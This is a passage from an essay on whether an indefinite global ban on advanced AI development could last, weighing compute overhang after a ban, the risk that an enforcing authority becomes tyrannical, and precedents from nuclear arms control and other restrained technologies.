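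The ban would probably end when the authority enforcing it did. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett warns that AI could then improve almost overnight, because developers would be free to use all the accumulated computing power. He expects a longer pause to produce a larger jump. If a ban stopped large training runs but let chips improve, and the price of computing halved every three years (the slow end of Barnett's historical range), the same money would buy about 1,000 times as much computing after thirty years. The MIRI draft would reduce this effect by stopping chip research and letting the coalition cap production. Progress might then resume at roughly its old speed, guided by better safety research if scientists had used the time well.

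But they would be resuming amid the distrust that a police state leaves behind. Rival successor states would each fear that another would build advanced AI first, and Forethought points out that countries outside a leading project might steal its AI, bomb the project or cut corners on safety. If one state won the race and could control what it had built, it might follow the short-lived tyranny that enforced the ban with a permanent one.

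### Whether a ban would lead to tyranny at all

All of this assumes that the authority becomes a tyranny, which many people doubt. The commenter who told Barnett that states would drop a pause before accepting totalitarianism found it hard to imagine Western countries agreeing to Bostrom's surveillance, or letting other states rule them to impose it. The commenter also thought that most of the benefit of pushing for a pause doesn't depend on making it indefinite, so a pause that governments later abandoned could still have been worthwhile.

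Barnett answers that governments have grown greatly over the last two centuries, and cites Bostrom's observation that human societies have tended to organise on ever larger scales. This trend makes a world government more plausible, but it isn't evidence that states would give up their independence to save an AI ban. Autocrats who already watch their own citizens would hardly want a foreign official to watch them. This objection is convincing while governments keep their armies and can leave the world authority, but weaker if they surrender their powers gradually, in one emergency after another. The Cato Institute notes that central governments in federations such as the United States, Canada and Australia have tended to gain power in this way despite their constitutions. It also doubts that global problems need a world government, since a few major powers can often deal with them by agreement,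 as they did with the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer.

Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point on the website of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On a page headed *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?* they argue that governments already ban dangerous technologies, and that one more ban would not bring totalitarianism, just as nuclear arms treaties did not. They think a ban imposed now could be no more intrusive for ordinary people than the control of nuclear materials, though another ten years of progress might change that. They insist that governments, too, must not build superintelligence. Nuclear arms control is a good precedent for control without tyranny, but a poor one for enforcers who go without the technology themselves. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their weapons for the time being, and those five have done much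 to stop others from getting them.

Heninger lists several restrained technologies besides American nuclear power. Opposition from scientists and activists has stopped research on geoengineering, even though it is not explicitly illegal. Regulators have made it very hard to test vaccines by deliberately infecting volunteers. One Chinese researcher edited the genes of human embryos that became children, and China arrested him. Heninger argues that research rarely moves to a country with looser rules, because innovation depends on clusters of skilled people, money and institutions that are hard to rebuild elsewhere. He grants that AI differs in some ways, since people can do the research remotely and copy the result as software. But he expects algorithms to improve much more slowly once talent and money have moved to other industries.

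These cases make a mild ban look quite feasible for several decades. They are less useful for judging how tempted an enforcer would be to break its own ban, because none of the technologies involved would have helped a frightened ruler stay in power. Weapons would have helped, and the restrictions on weapons that Heninger records have worked less well. About ten countries have nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union broke the treaty on biological weapons.

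Most of the global pauses he found have lasted around fifty years, so he is cautious about anything longer. But he doubts that a police state could maintain a ban for a thousand years more easily than ordinary regulators could. Any institution that lasts that long has to persuade each new generation that it is worth keeping, and a police state won't survive once even its elite has stopped believing in it. Ordinary regulators would also have to persuade people who had never seen the danger the ban was meant to prevent.
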